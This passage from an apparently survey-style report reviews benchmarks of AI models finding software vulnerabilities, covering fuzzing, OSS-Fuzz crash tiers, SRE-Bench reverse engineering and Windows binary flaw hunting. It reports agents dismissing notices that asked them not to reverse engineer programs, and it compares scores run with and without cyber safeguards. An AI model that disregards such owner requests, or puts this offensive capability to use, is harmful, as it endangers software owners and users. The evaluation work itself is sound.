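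Newer models did better in the blind trials. Pogorelec reports that, using code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, a Russian account of the study (Antipov, 2026), reports that Opus 5.5 found 13.

The researchers could score these trials only because they already had the fixes. They ran each input on the patched and unpatched programs and counted a success if the results differed. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run but didn't learn which ones worked until the run was over. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected a correct understanding of the bug. Lucky guesses are possible with so many inputs, but fuzzing failed almost completely, which suggests that luck was rarely enough.

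An unknown bug has no patch to check a finding against, so a search for new logic bugs needs another way to confirm them. This is easier when the target has an unusually clear rule. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, for example, must reject unsafe programs before the kernel runs them, so accepting one is evidence of a bug. Antipov reports that the proof method found more than a hundred violations there, including one from 2020 that let a local user gain extra privileges. It also found several dozen type-safety violations in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Business software may have no rule this explicit, so someone who knows its purpose may have to decide whether a report describes a bug or a deliberate design choice.

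### Remembered flaws and unknown totals

The main doubt about benchmarks of past flaws is contamination, since models may have trained on an open-source project's public code, bug reports and patches. Wang and colleagues tested CyberGym for this by comparing flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.1% of the later ones, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. They saw no strong evidence of contamination, but the test was not very sensitive, because only 139 of the 1,507 flaws came from the newer collection they had added. If the later group was about that size, GPT-4.1's drop amounts to about six flaws, which could be chance.

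The comparison also fails for models trained on data from after April 2025, because CyberGym has no newer flaws to serve as the unseen group. In its logic-bug study, Anthropic instead tested recall by asking each model about the 21 bugs without showing it the source code. Antipov reports that newer models had memorized some of the older bugs, so part of the improvement between model generations could come from memorization.

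An agent with internet access can look up the answer instead of remembering it. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, agents could go online, and GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. The logs recorded agents opening the exact fix for a flaw or downloading an input known to trigger it. Lee and colleagues then took the agents offline, and GPT-5.5's total fell to 106. They changed the privileges and grading at the same time, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of internet access alone.

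One remedy is to keep collecting newer flaws. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a small benchmark on the blog *I've done some things*, tested whether models could find nine bugs without hints. Its creator believed the bugs were too recent for any of the tested models to know, and chose ones that Mythos had found and that several models could recognise when pointed at them. This selection confirms that the tasks are solvable, but it leaves out bugs that current models can't recognise. Nine bugs are also too few to separate models with similar abilities.

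Testing on zero-days guards better against contamination, because no bug report or patch exists that could have been in the model's training data. In 2025, Wang and colleagues looked for zero-days by running GPT-4.1 on the latest versions of 431 projects with no description of any flaw. The agent produced 16 crashes, from which they confirmed eight distinct vulnerabilities. Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tested it on open-source code and found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

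These counts can't be turned into an ordinary test score, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. Two measures show the problem:

precision = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws reported

recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws in the program

People can estimate precision by checking the reports. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, a precision of 90.8%. The rest would have the same precision only if the reviewed reports were typical. Even checking every report correctly would leave recall unknown, because no one can count the flaws that haven't been found.

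A benchmark of known flaws doesn't include every bug in the code, so a model could get a perfect score and miss all the others. In the old program versions that Anthropic used for its logic-bug study, the models and methods found 316 distinct bugs besides the 21 in the benchmark. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127 to developers.

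## Fuzzing benchmarks and the access fuzzers need

All the flaws in CyberGym were found by fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is decades older than language models, and researchers who compare fuzzers have had to decide what information a tool may use and what counts as finding a bug. AI evaluators face the same choices and have reused many of the same programs.

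### How coverage guides a fuzzer

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the term "fuzzing" to a 1990 paper about a program that fed random characters to other programs. Many modern fuzzers start from ordinary inputs, called seeds, and make small changes to them. For an image viewer, the seeds might be a few valid pictures. An oracle, often a sanitizer, checks each run for errors.

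Random changes alone rarely get deep into a program. Suppose a program processes a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed pattern. Random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, it moves on to the second check when the first byte is correct. A fuzzer that can detect this keeps the input and starts changing the second byte. Each byte then takes about 256 tries on average, so all four take roughly 1,000.

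Coverage is the record of which parts of the code ran. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code and builds further inputs from it. This feedback doesn't help, for example, when the program checks a four-byte value in a single comparison, because an input with three correct bytes runs the same code as one with none.

### Coverage without source code

If the source code is available, the compiler can insert small markers throughout the program that record coverage with little delay. Without the source, a fuzzer can run the binary in an emulator, which translates the instructions as the program runs and records which ones it reaches. *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) measured overheads as high as 1,000% for the emulator mode of AFL, a widely used fuzzer, so some programs took about eleven times as long to run. In *Binary-level Directed Fuzzing for Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities*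 (2020), AFL ran between 2 and 22.5 times slower in this mode, depending on the program.

A tool can also add the markers to the binary before the fuzzer runs it. The tool must first work out how the pieces of machine code fit together, and it can't measure any code it misses.

A remote tester normally gets no coverage, because both the markers and the emulator have to run on the target's machine. Losing the private copy therefore leaves a fuzzer without guidance, whereas losing the source code mainly slows its search. The same may not hold for AI models. They lose more than a fuzzer does when only the binary is available, because a fuzzer doesn't use the names and comments in source code.

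Researchers have long classified fuzzers by the information the tools use. In the scheme Manès and colleagues describe, a black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic, for example to calculate which input would make the program follow a chosen path. A grey-box fuzzer collects partial information, such as coverage, and can test more inputs than a white-box fuzzer because it does less analysis.

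These colours don't match the three access levels. A fuzzer that ignores the source code is black-box even when the source code is on the same computer. A fuzzer that collects coverage from a binary is grey-box in this scheme, but *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024) classifies any fuzzer without source access as black-box.

### FuzzBench and Magma

*FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021) presents a free Google service that compares fuzzers on open-source programs. The programs come from OSS-Fuzz, which at the time continuously tested about 400 projects. Each project has one or more entry points, small pieces of code that pass the fuzzer's inputs to a particular part of the program. FuzzBench uses just over 20 of these entry points by default, including some for a database and several image and font libraries.

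Fuzzing results depend heavily on chance, so each fuzzer gets 20 runs of 23 hours on every program. Metzman and colleagues estimated that a thorough comparison of ten fuzzers takes about 11 years of processor time and could cost over $2,000 on Google's cloud service.

FuzzBench can count bugs, but its main measure is code coverage. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, and known bugs are too rare to evaluate a fuzzer fully. Still, the fuzzer with the most coverage doesn't always find the most bugs. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Liu, Metzman et al., 2023) compared 12 fuzzers on FuzzBench, and AFL found more bugs than its successor AFL++ while covering less code.

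That result rests on only 15 bugs, so it could be partly chance. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chance affects such rankings. It repeatedly split a benchmark's programs into random halves and checked whether the fuzzers ranked in the same order on both halves. Rankings by coverage agreed strongly, but rankings by bugs found agreed only weakly on FuzzBench. Rankings of AI models based on a handful of bugs may have the same problem.

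*Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) measures bug finding directly. It puts 118 real bugs back into recent versions of seven open-source programs and adds a check to the source code beside each one. The benchmark separates three stages of finding a bug. A fuzzer reaches a bug when the faulty code runs, triggers it when the input meets the conditions for the fault, and detects it when the fuzzer or a sanitizer registers that something went wrong.

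In the hotel's guest book program, every name reaches the faulty length check, but only names of 33 to 64 characters trigger the flaw. Coverage doesn't show whether a fuzzer is getting closer to those lengths, because a name of 10 characters and one of 30 run the same code.

In 24-hour tests, seven fuzzers together reached 74 of Magma's 118 bugs and triggered 43. Only 54 of the bugs had a known triggering input, so some of the others may be impossible to trigger. The fuzzers reached one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within ten seconds but needed an average of up to 20 hours to trigger it. Sanitizers can't detect another of the bugs, a logic error in which an image library returns two different results for the same query.

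The gap between reaching and triggering persists in the current version of Magma, which has 127 bugs in nine programs. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers on it for 24 hours. Together the fuzzers reached 77 bugs and triggered 43. AFL++ triggered 40 and libFuzzer 10.

### Fuzzing network services

Servers are harder to fuzz than image libraries because their behaviour depends on earlier messages. A file server, for example, may accept a transfer command only after a login. *ProFuzzBench* (Natella and Pham, 2021) is a benchmark of 11 open-source servers for 10 network protocols, including those for email, file transfer and internet calls. It was still widely used in 2026, when *APFuzz* compared network protocol fuzzers on it.

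ProFuzzBench depends on source access, although it resembles a test of remote probing. Natella and Pham modify the servers' code, compile it with coverage markers, and run everything on one machine. Many of the modifications remove randomness, because coverage feedback works properly only if the same input always runs the same code. Others shorten delays.

One modification changes the reply codes of a video streaming server. The original server sent the same code after every successful request. The modified version sends different codes for "play" and "pause", and the fuzzer can use them to identify the server's state. A tester probing someone else's server would not have this information.

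Even with these changes, fuzzing a server is slow. Fuzzers can run simple programs thousands of times a second, but they ran the internet call server fewer than five times a second. At five runs a second, a fuzzer makes 432,000 tries a day, compared with 86.4 million at 1,000 runs a second. A remote tester would also have to wait for messages to cross the network.

All three benchmarks therefore assume source access, whatever the target:

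| Benchmark | Targets | Main measure | How it uses the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzBench | Just over 20 open-source programs | Code coverage | Compiles each program for the fuzzer, and again to measure coverage |
| Magma (current version) | 9 open-source programs with 127 known bugs | Bugs reached, triggered and detected | Puts old bugs back and adds a check beside each |
| ProFuzzBench | 11 open-source network servers | Code coverage | Modifies each server and compiles it with coverage markers |

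### AI models on OSS-Fuzz projects

Anthropic uses OSS-Fuzz projects to test its own models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier severity scale, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. The highest tiers require exploitation as well as discovery.

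Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in roughly 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also took full control of ten fully patched targets. Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6, and the gap was much wider at the highest tiers. Both totals may count the same flaw more than once, since two entry points into one project can lead to the same bug.

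Later results from Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test can't be combined with the April results to show a trend. Epoch AI cites later crash rates of 61.5% for Opus 4.8, 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 80% for Mythos 5. In the April test, Mythos Preview's 595 crashes came to 8.5% of the entry points, so the two sets of results must differ in their tasks or their counting.

### SWE-Test

For *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) created tasks for AI agents by running the fuzzer AFL++ on open-source programs and recording inputs that reached code deep inside them. An agent receives the source code and must produce its own input that makes the program take the same branch as a recorded one. The evaluator therefore knows that a solution exists, and the agent is unlikely to have seen it in training because it is unpublished.

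The benchmark has three modes. In the open-loop mode, which has 60 tasks, the agent must work out an input from the source code without feedback on how close it is. The feedback-enabled mode uses the same tasks but lets the agent check its progress. In the online arena, the agent has no particular goal. It sees which code remains uncovered and tries to reach as much of it as possible while looking for bugs.

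Seven models, all from Chinese developers, attempted the first two modes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool:

| Model | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| Average | 19.3% | 36.4% |

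This is one of the few experiments that change how a model can interact with a target while keeping what it can read the same. Feedback nearly doubled the average score but barely helped the strongest model. Part of this feedback resembles a hint, because it measures how closely the agent's input follows the path of the hidden solution. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no solution to compare with, so the experiment may overstate the value of ordinary coverage feedback.

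Like fuzzers on Magma, the agents often found it easier to reach the relevant code than to work out what input it needed. With feedback, they reached the right function in 75% of attempts but took the required branch in only 48% of those. The scaffold also affected scores. With feedback, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 35% in Claude Code but 21% in Terminus 2.

The online arena comes closest to a search for unknown bugs. Shi and colleagues first fuzzed 11 programs for 72 hours each to cover the easy code. Five models then continued from the fuzzer's saved inputs for 12 hours per program. Together they found 13 distinct bugs in six programs, and individual models found between zero and seven. The agents found bugs that the first 72 hours had missed, but Shi and colleagues don't report what a fuzzer would have found in another 12 hours, so the result doesn't show that the agents did better than continued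 fuzzing.

### The FFmpeg flaw

The best-known flaw that fuzzers missed and a model found is a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which Mythos Preview discovered in 2026. Shi and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without exposing the flaw. Carlini and colleagues write that the underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when the code was reorganised. They didn't consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

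Magma's distinction between reaching and triggering helps explain how the flaw survived. A video triggers it only by dividing a single frame into far more sections than any normal video does. A fuzzer guided by coverage is unlikely to keep adding sections, because each extra one may run the same code as the last. A model that reads the code can notice that two parts of the program make conflicting assumptions about how many sections a frame can have.

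A line in a video decoder can run many times for a single file, so the five million runs may have come from far fewer videos. Still, FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and both fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw. The case shows that a model with source code can find a bug that extensive fuzzing has missed.

The example doesn't show how often this happens, or how many bugs a fuzzer would find that the model would miss. Anthropic chose it after the search, and the same model found little in curl. Carlini and colleagues report that several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000, found several other important vulnerabilities. The same money would have bought about 50 years of processor time for fuzzing at the cloud prices Metzman and colleagues gave in 2021.

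The choice of bugs can also determine whether fuzzers or models do better. Fuzzers found every flaw in CyberGym, so a model could at best match them there. In code that fuzzers have tested for years, the remaining bugs are the ones they missed, which favours the model. A fair comparison would run both on the same untested code, with the same budget and oracle, and count the distinct bugs each found.

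## Reverse engineering software without its source code

Much of the software that attackers exploit has no public source code. According to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), 46.5% of the 1,635 vulnerabilities in a leading catalogue of exploited flaws affect software from vendors that don't release source code.

To find a flaw in a binary, a model must understand what the program does and notice where it goes wrong. In the hotel's guest book program, the model must recognise that the comparison with 64 limits the length of a name, then notice that the limit is too high. Most reverse engineering benchmarks test only whether a model understands the program, so a high score doesn't show that it can find vulnerabilities in binaries.

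### What an analyst has to recover

A disassembler, the most basic reverse-engineering tool, translates a binary's bytes into processor instructions. The analyst then has to work out where each function starts and ends, what information it receives, which other functions it calls, and how the program arranges its data in memory. A decompiler produces a first draft of this analysis.

A decompiler's C-like output is easier to read than machine instructions, but it can hide the facts that matter most for security. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the expression "param_2 + 0x48", which typically means a location 72 bytes past an address passed to the function. In the source code, that location would have a name and usually a declared size. A reader of the decompiled code has to find the code that reserved the memory to learn how much fits there, and that code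 may be in a function that never calls this one.

Many programs also choose which function to call at run time, by looking up its address in a table. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) points out that this hides the destination of many calls in Windows components. An analyst can't follow data into the next function without knowing which function it is. The researchers wrote a tool that identifies many of these functions and adds their names to the decompiled code, but it fails when the table comes from another file.

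If the analyst can run the program, they can use a debugger to pause it and see what is in memory. This shows what the program does on the input they ran, but not on others.

### How SRE-Bench tests understanding

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, the most demanding published test of whether AI agents can understand binaries. The team includes researchers from several universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the test's 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines of code each. The team has not released the programs and runs the test itself for anyone who wants a model evaluated.

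| Type of program | Number | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 4 | Work out an encrypted message format and write a client that uses it correctly |
| Game | 4 | Trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play |
| File format | 4 | Write a decoder, given only the program that creates the files |
| Malware | 4 | Write a tool that removes the effects of a harmless imitation and leaves other data intact |
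| Firmware | 3 | Gain increasing control of a simulated microcontroller |

These tasks let a computer grade understanding without asking the agent to explain anything. An agent that can restore compressed files exactly must have worked out how the compressor changed them. The researchers ran agents on unfinished tasks to look for shortcuts. In one early game, an agent found a hidden behaviour by searching the binary for its name, which the programmers had left in by mistake.

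The researchers compiled eight ordinary and eight protected versions of each of the 16 non-firmware programs. The ordinary versions differ in whether the compiler optimised the code, whether it kept the names, and whether the file includes its own copy of the libraries it uses. The researchers also compiled two versions of each of the three firmware programs, for a total of 262 binaries (16 × 16 + 3 × 2). Each binary has six tasks, which makes 1,572 tasks in all.

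The protected versions draw on 44 protections that make a program harder to analyse without changing its behaviour. Some encrypt the code until the program needs it, and others interfere with debuggers or plant misleading text. Commercial software and malware use similar methods.

The 262 binaries come from only 19 programs, so they are less varied than 262 separate programs would be. An agent suited to one program could raise its score by up to 16 binaries. The programs are also far smaller than an operating system or a browser, which can have millions of lines of code.

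Spence and colleagues left out exploit development and similar security tasks so that the score would measure only reverse engineering. The firmware tasks come closest to an attack, but they make up only six of the 262 binaries.

### Why the programs are private

Recognising a program can help a model reverse engineer it, even if the answer was not in the training data. For example, a model that identifies a well-known compression tool can look for the expected steps in the binary. Contamination is therefore a broader problem here than in many benchmarks, where it matters mainly if the training data included the answer.

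Spence and colleagues tested this with one compression task on three programs, each in the same eight unprotected versions. The programs were a small private program, the public tool gzip with about 200 lines changed, and a full-size private program from the benchmark.

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-5.5 solved | Average cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
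| Modified gzip | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
| Private, full size | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

Both models easily solved the small private program, so keeping a program private was not enough to make it hard. The models' results differed only on the large private program. Spence and colleagues attribute the low cost of the gzip task to the models' familiarity with the public code. But the programs also differ in design, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from familiarity.

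Commercial products often contain open-source components, so a model that recognises code from its training data could help a real attacker too. A score on private programs better measures the ability to analyse unfamiliar code, but it may understate how well a model would do on a product built largely from public code.

### From 31.5% to 88.0%

In August 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of five models on SRE-Bench, had fully solved 31.5% of the binaries. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had solved 88.0% in a single attempt. The test conditions differed, so the gap between the two figures overstates the improvement.

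The August figure comes from what Spence and colleagues call the public-facing setting, where every model ran in the same simple scaffold with its provider's safeguards on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours. The 88.0% comes from an unconstrained setting, where OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, without cyber safeguards or a budget limit. In both settings, a binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks.

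The public-facing percentages leave out runs that ended in a refusal or exceeded the amount of text the model could handle, while the unconstrained percentages cover all 262 binaries, with four attempts at each.

| Model | Public-facing: solved, of binaries graded | Public-facing: share of all 262 | Unconstrained: one attempt | Unconstrained: within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 of 181 (82.3%) | 56.9% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
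| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 of 254 (31.5%) | 30.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 of 223 (26.9%) | 22.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 256 (12.5%) | 12.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 262 (3.8%) | 3.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.5 | 2 of 218 (0.9%) | 0.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
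| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2 of 262 (0.8%) | 0.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 262 (0%) | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both settings, and its score rose from 31.5% to 55.8% (55.9% in OpenAI's announcement). The test conditions therefore account for about 24 points of the apparent 56-point rise. The other 32 points are a real difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

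The public-facing results also show a large gain, but its size depends on how one counts refusals. GPT-6 Astra produced no gradable result on 81 binaries, mostly because it refused on safety grounds. If those count as failures, its score falls from 82.3% to 56.9%. The 81 binaries include all the games and firmware. Games were its weakest category in the unconstrained tests, where it solved about 68% of them per attempt, so the 82.3% excludes tasks on which it would probably have scored below its average.

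OpenAI's announcement also lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%. This matches the model's public-facing score, so the table appears to compare an unrestricted OpenAI model with a restricted Anthropic one. Opus 5.5's 82.1% is a closer comparison, though that model scored 76.3% before the evaluators added a sentence to the instructions explaining how they graded the malware tasks.

Results also depend on how much computation the model uses. Developers can set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before acting. In the unconstrained tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries per attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at the maximum. An evaluator who tested only at medium effort would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

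GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.2% within four attempts relies on a private grader to recognise a correct answer, and no real analyst would have one. On 69 of the 262 binaries, the model produced both correct and incorrect answers. Someone using it on unfamiliar software would have to work out which to trust, and the study didn't test whether the model could do this itself.

In OpenAI's results, the gap between two models was also much wider without source code. On SEC-bench Pro, where the agent receives source code, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%, a gap of about 6 points. On SRE-Bench, the gap was 32 points. These figures support Spence and colleagues' conclusion that success with source code doesn't necessarily carry over to binaries. But the difference doesn't come from access alone, because SEC-bench Pro requires a crashing input and SRE-Bench requires a working account of the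 program.

### Names, optimisation and protection

Comparing the many versions of each SRE-Bench program shows which features of a binary make it hard for models to analyze. Access to tools explains little of the difference in scores between models. Vals AI reports that every agent had the same professional toolkit and that nearly all runs, whether they scored high or low, used a disassembler and a decompiler.

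The weaker models depended most on names. In the public-facing tests on unprotected binaries, stripping the names cut the scores of the four weakest models, including GPT-5.5, by 50% to 71%. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 fell by 10% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra's score did not drop.

Compiler optimisation, a major obstacle for human analysts, hardly affected the four strongest models. Static linking, which copies library code into the program and gives the analyst more to sort through, hardly affected them either. DAPLab took this as a sign that agents match patterns more than they reason about what the code means. This explanation fits the weaker models, which relied heavily on names, but it fits GPT-6 Astra less well, because it reproduced the exact behaviour of unfamiliar programs and did just as well without the names.

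The effect of protection varied the most across models. On otherwise identical binaries, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 of the six tasks, and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although each task it completed cost about 1.5 times as much.

Fable 5.1's collapse may be due more to the test conditions than to its ability. OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards. In the unconstrained tests, Mythos 5.1 solved 53.9% of its attempts on unprotected binaries and between 50.0% and 53.1% on each of the eight kinds of protected binary. The two settings use different scaffolds, limits and measures, so it is unclear which condition made the difference. Still, the results show that a model that appears unable to handle protected binaries in one setup can cope with them in another.

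The researchers also tried protecting programs with notices that asked AI agents not to reverse engineer them. Capable agents dismissed the notices in one step. In one version, the notices even helped an agent find the protected code.

### Smaller tests of understanding

Other reverse engineering benchmarks are easier to build and repeat than SRE-Bench, but they use smaller or more familiar programs. Spence and colleagues describe three of them.

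CREBench tests whether a model can understand encryption code. It has 432 binaries built from 48 programs, which average 526 lines. Each binary comes with four tasks. Thirty-nine of the programs are slightly modified from open-source projects, so a model may recognise them.

*CrackMeBench* (2026) uses crackmes, small programs written as reverse engineering puzzles. A typical crackme accepts only a certain password or key, which the solver has to work out from the binary. The benchmark's 12 programs are original, which reduces contamination, but they average only 36 lines. GPT-5.5 solved every version of an unprotected private program about thirty times that size, so puzzles this small probably can't distinguish between the strongest models unless their protection makes them much harder.

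ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled open-source program and its documentation, and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent is not allowed to use a decompiler. The targets include SQLite and FFmpeg, which models are likely to know from training. An agent could do well by running the program, reading the documentation and remembering similar code, without learning much from the program's machine code.

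These tests all infer understanding from something the agent produces. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) measures it more directly, by giving agents and human reverse engineers the same binaries to analyse and grading both on the same scale. It also compares the routes they take through the code, since two analysts can reach the same answer in different ways.

### Finding flaws in Windows components

The best evidence on discovery comes from commercial software. Lee, Kim and Zhang built SLYP, a scaffold that searches binaries for vulnerabilities and tries to confirm them. They tested it on 20 Windows components from ten system services. Ordinary programs can send requests to these components, which often run with greater privileges, so a flaw in one can give a restricted program more control of the computer.

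The flaws in this test all depend on timing. A component may handle two requests at once, and one request can free memory that the other is still using. Each line of code may look correct by itself, so to see the problem, the analyst must recognise that two functions share memory, that they can run at the same time, and that nothing makes one wait for the other.

The components have 379 functions that outside programs can call, of which 64 were vulnerable. The researchers told the agents what kind of flaw to look for. They ran SLYP with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared it with Codex using GPT-5.4 and Claude Code using Opus 4.6. By default, Codex and Claude Code could decompile and disassemble functions and look them up by name or address. The full set of tools also let an agent trace calls between functions, get the information needed to start a component, and run test programs under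 a debugger.

For the second part of the study, the researchers divided the flaws into 40 cases. In each case, the agents received one or two vulnerable functions and had to write a program that crashed the component.

| Agent | Model | Tools | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False reports | Confirmed crashes (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | Full | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | Basic | 62 | 6 | 2 |
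| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Basic | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Full | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| SLYP | Opus 4.6 | Full | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| SLYP | Opus 4.6 | Basic | 59 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | Basic | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | Full | 62 | 4 | 26 |

With basic tools, the general-purpose agents Codex and Claude Code found most of the flaws but confirmed none, while SLYP's best result was 27 of 40 crashes. Adding one tool, which compiled and ran test programs and recorded crashes, raised each general-purpose agent from 0 to 13. With the same tools as SLYP, both did nearly as well as it did, so most of SLYP's advantage came from its tools.

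The zeros are weak evidence of the models' ability, because the default agents could read the binary but could not run tests against it. The extra tools also increased the agents' access by giving them a running copy. A benchmark that reports "binary-only" results without saying whether the agent could run the target would hide this difference.

The choice of model affected confirmation more than discovery. With SLYP's full tools, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 found 42 of the 64 vulnerable functions but crashed the component in only five of 40 cases. Even after the researchers improved it, a conventional analysis program designed for the same kind of flaw found at most 35 of the functions and made 216 false reports.

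SLYP may have missed flaws despite its perfect score, because the list of 64 may be incomplete. The list consists of flaws that the three agents found and the researchers confirmed, plus some that other people had already reported. The discovery scores also use the best of three runs on each component, so a user who ran an agent once should expect it to find fewer flaws.

The researchers also restored many function names using files that Microsoft publishes to help developers trace crashes, so the components were not fully stripped in practice. GPT-5.5 lost at least half its SRE-Bench score without names, so the older GPT-5.4 might have found considerably fewer flaws in these components without them.

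The method also worked outside the benchmark. Lee, Kim and Zhang reported 39 zero-days to Microsoft, 31 in Windows services and eight in kernel drivers, and received $203,000 in bounties. For the drivers, they changed the instructions but kept the same core tools. Because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, the study has no matching test with it to measure how much harder the search was with only binaries.

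### Stripped binaries and missing evidence

Zheng and colleagues come closer to comparing access levels because they used open-source projects. They chose 20 known vulnerabilities in ten projects, compiled the programs, and stripped the names. Each flaw lets the program read or write outside the memory it reserved, as the guest book does when a name is too long.

Veritas works in three stages. A conventional analysis program first traces how outside input could reach a risky memory operation and keeps only the functions along that route. GPT-5.4 then reads those functions one at a time and tracks sizes and limits. It is given decompiled code throughout, plus a more exact but harder-to-read translation of the binary at the start and end of the route. Finally, a group of agents runs the program under a debugger to test each suspected flaw.

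| System | Access | Known flaws found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Veritas | Stripped binary | 18 |
| Claude Code | Source code | 7 |
| RepoAudit, a specialised auditing agent | Source code | 6 |
| Codex | Source code | 5 |
| Claude Code with code review instructions | Source code | 5 |
| Claude Code with binary analysis tools and instructions | Stripped binary | 5 |

Veritas found far more flaws without source code than Codex and Claude Code found with it. But Veritas was looking for one type of flaw, with a method designed for it, while the other two had two hours for a general audit, so the result doesn't mean that binaries are easier to audit. At the study's average prices, finding and checking all of Veritas's candidates would cost about $390 per program version, compared with about $21 for Claude Code's audit.

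The two Claude Code variants with extra instructions are a closer match, and each found five flaws. But only the binary variant had instructions aimed at this type of flaw, and those instructions could have made up for the missing source code. A substantial effect of access could also be hard to detect with only 20 flaws in total.

Access to source code didn't guarantee success. Claude Code found the right part of a program that reads scientific data files, but concluded that the program reserved as much memory as it would write. It had overlooked a multiplication that could make the reserved space too small. Veritas found the flaw in the binary because its first stage marked the relevant values and the model then checked them step by step. However, RepoAudit found all five flaws in that project using source code, while Veritas found only three.

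The binaries were also easier to analyse than most commercial software. Zheng and colleagues compiled them without optimisation and kept only cases where enough of the program's structure survived to check the results. The flaws were already public, so some may have been in GPT-5.4's training data. Veritas also found a zero-day in an Apple library for 3D scenes, but a single find does not show how often the method would succeed on commercial software.

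### Closed-source findings from Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic used a simpler method to search commercial software with Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues first had the model reconstruct plausible source code from a stripped binary. They then gave it the reconstruction and the original binary and asked it to look for vulnerabilities, checking its findings against the binary where appropriate. They ran this search many times, as they had with open-source projects.

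The binary is still necessary because the reconstructed source may contain mistakes. The model could find a flaw that exists only in the reconstruction, or miss one that it accidentally corrected. If such errors are rare, reconstructed source could largely remove the disadvantage of working from a binary, but Carlini and colleagues don't report an error rate.

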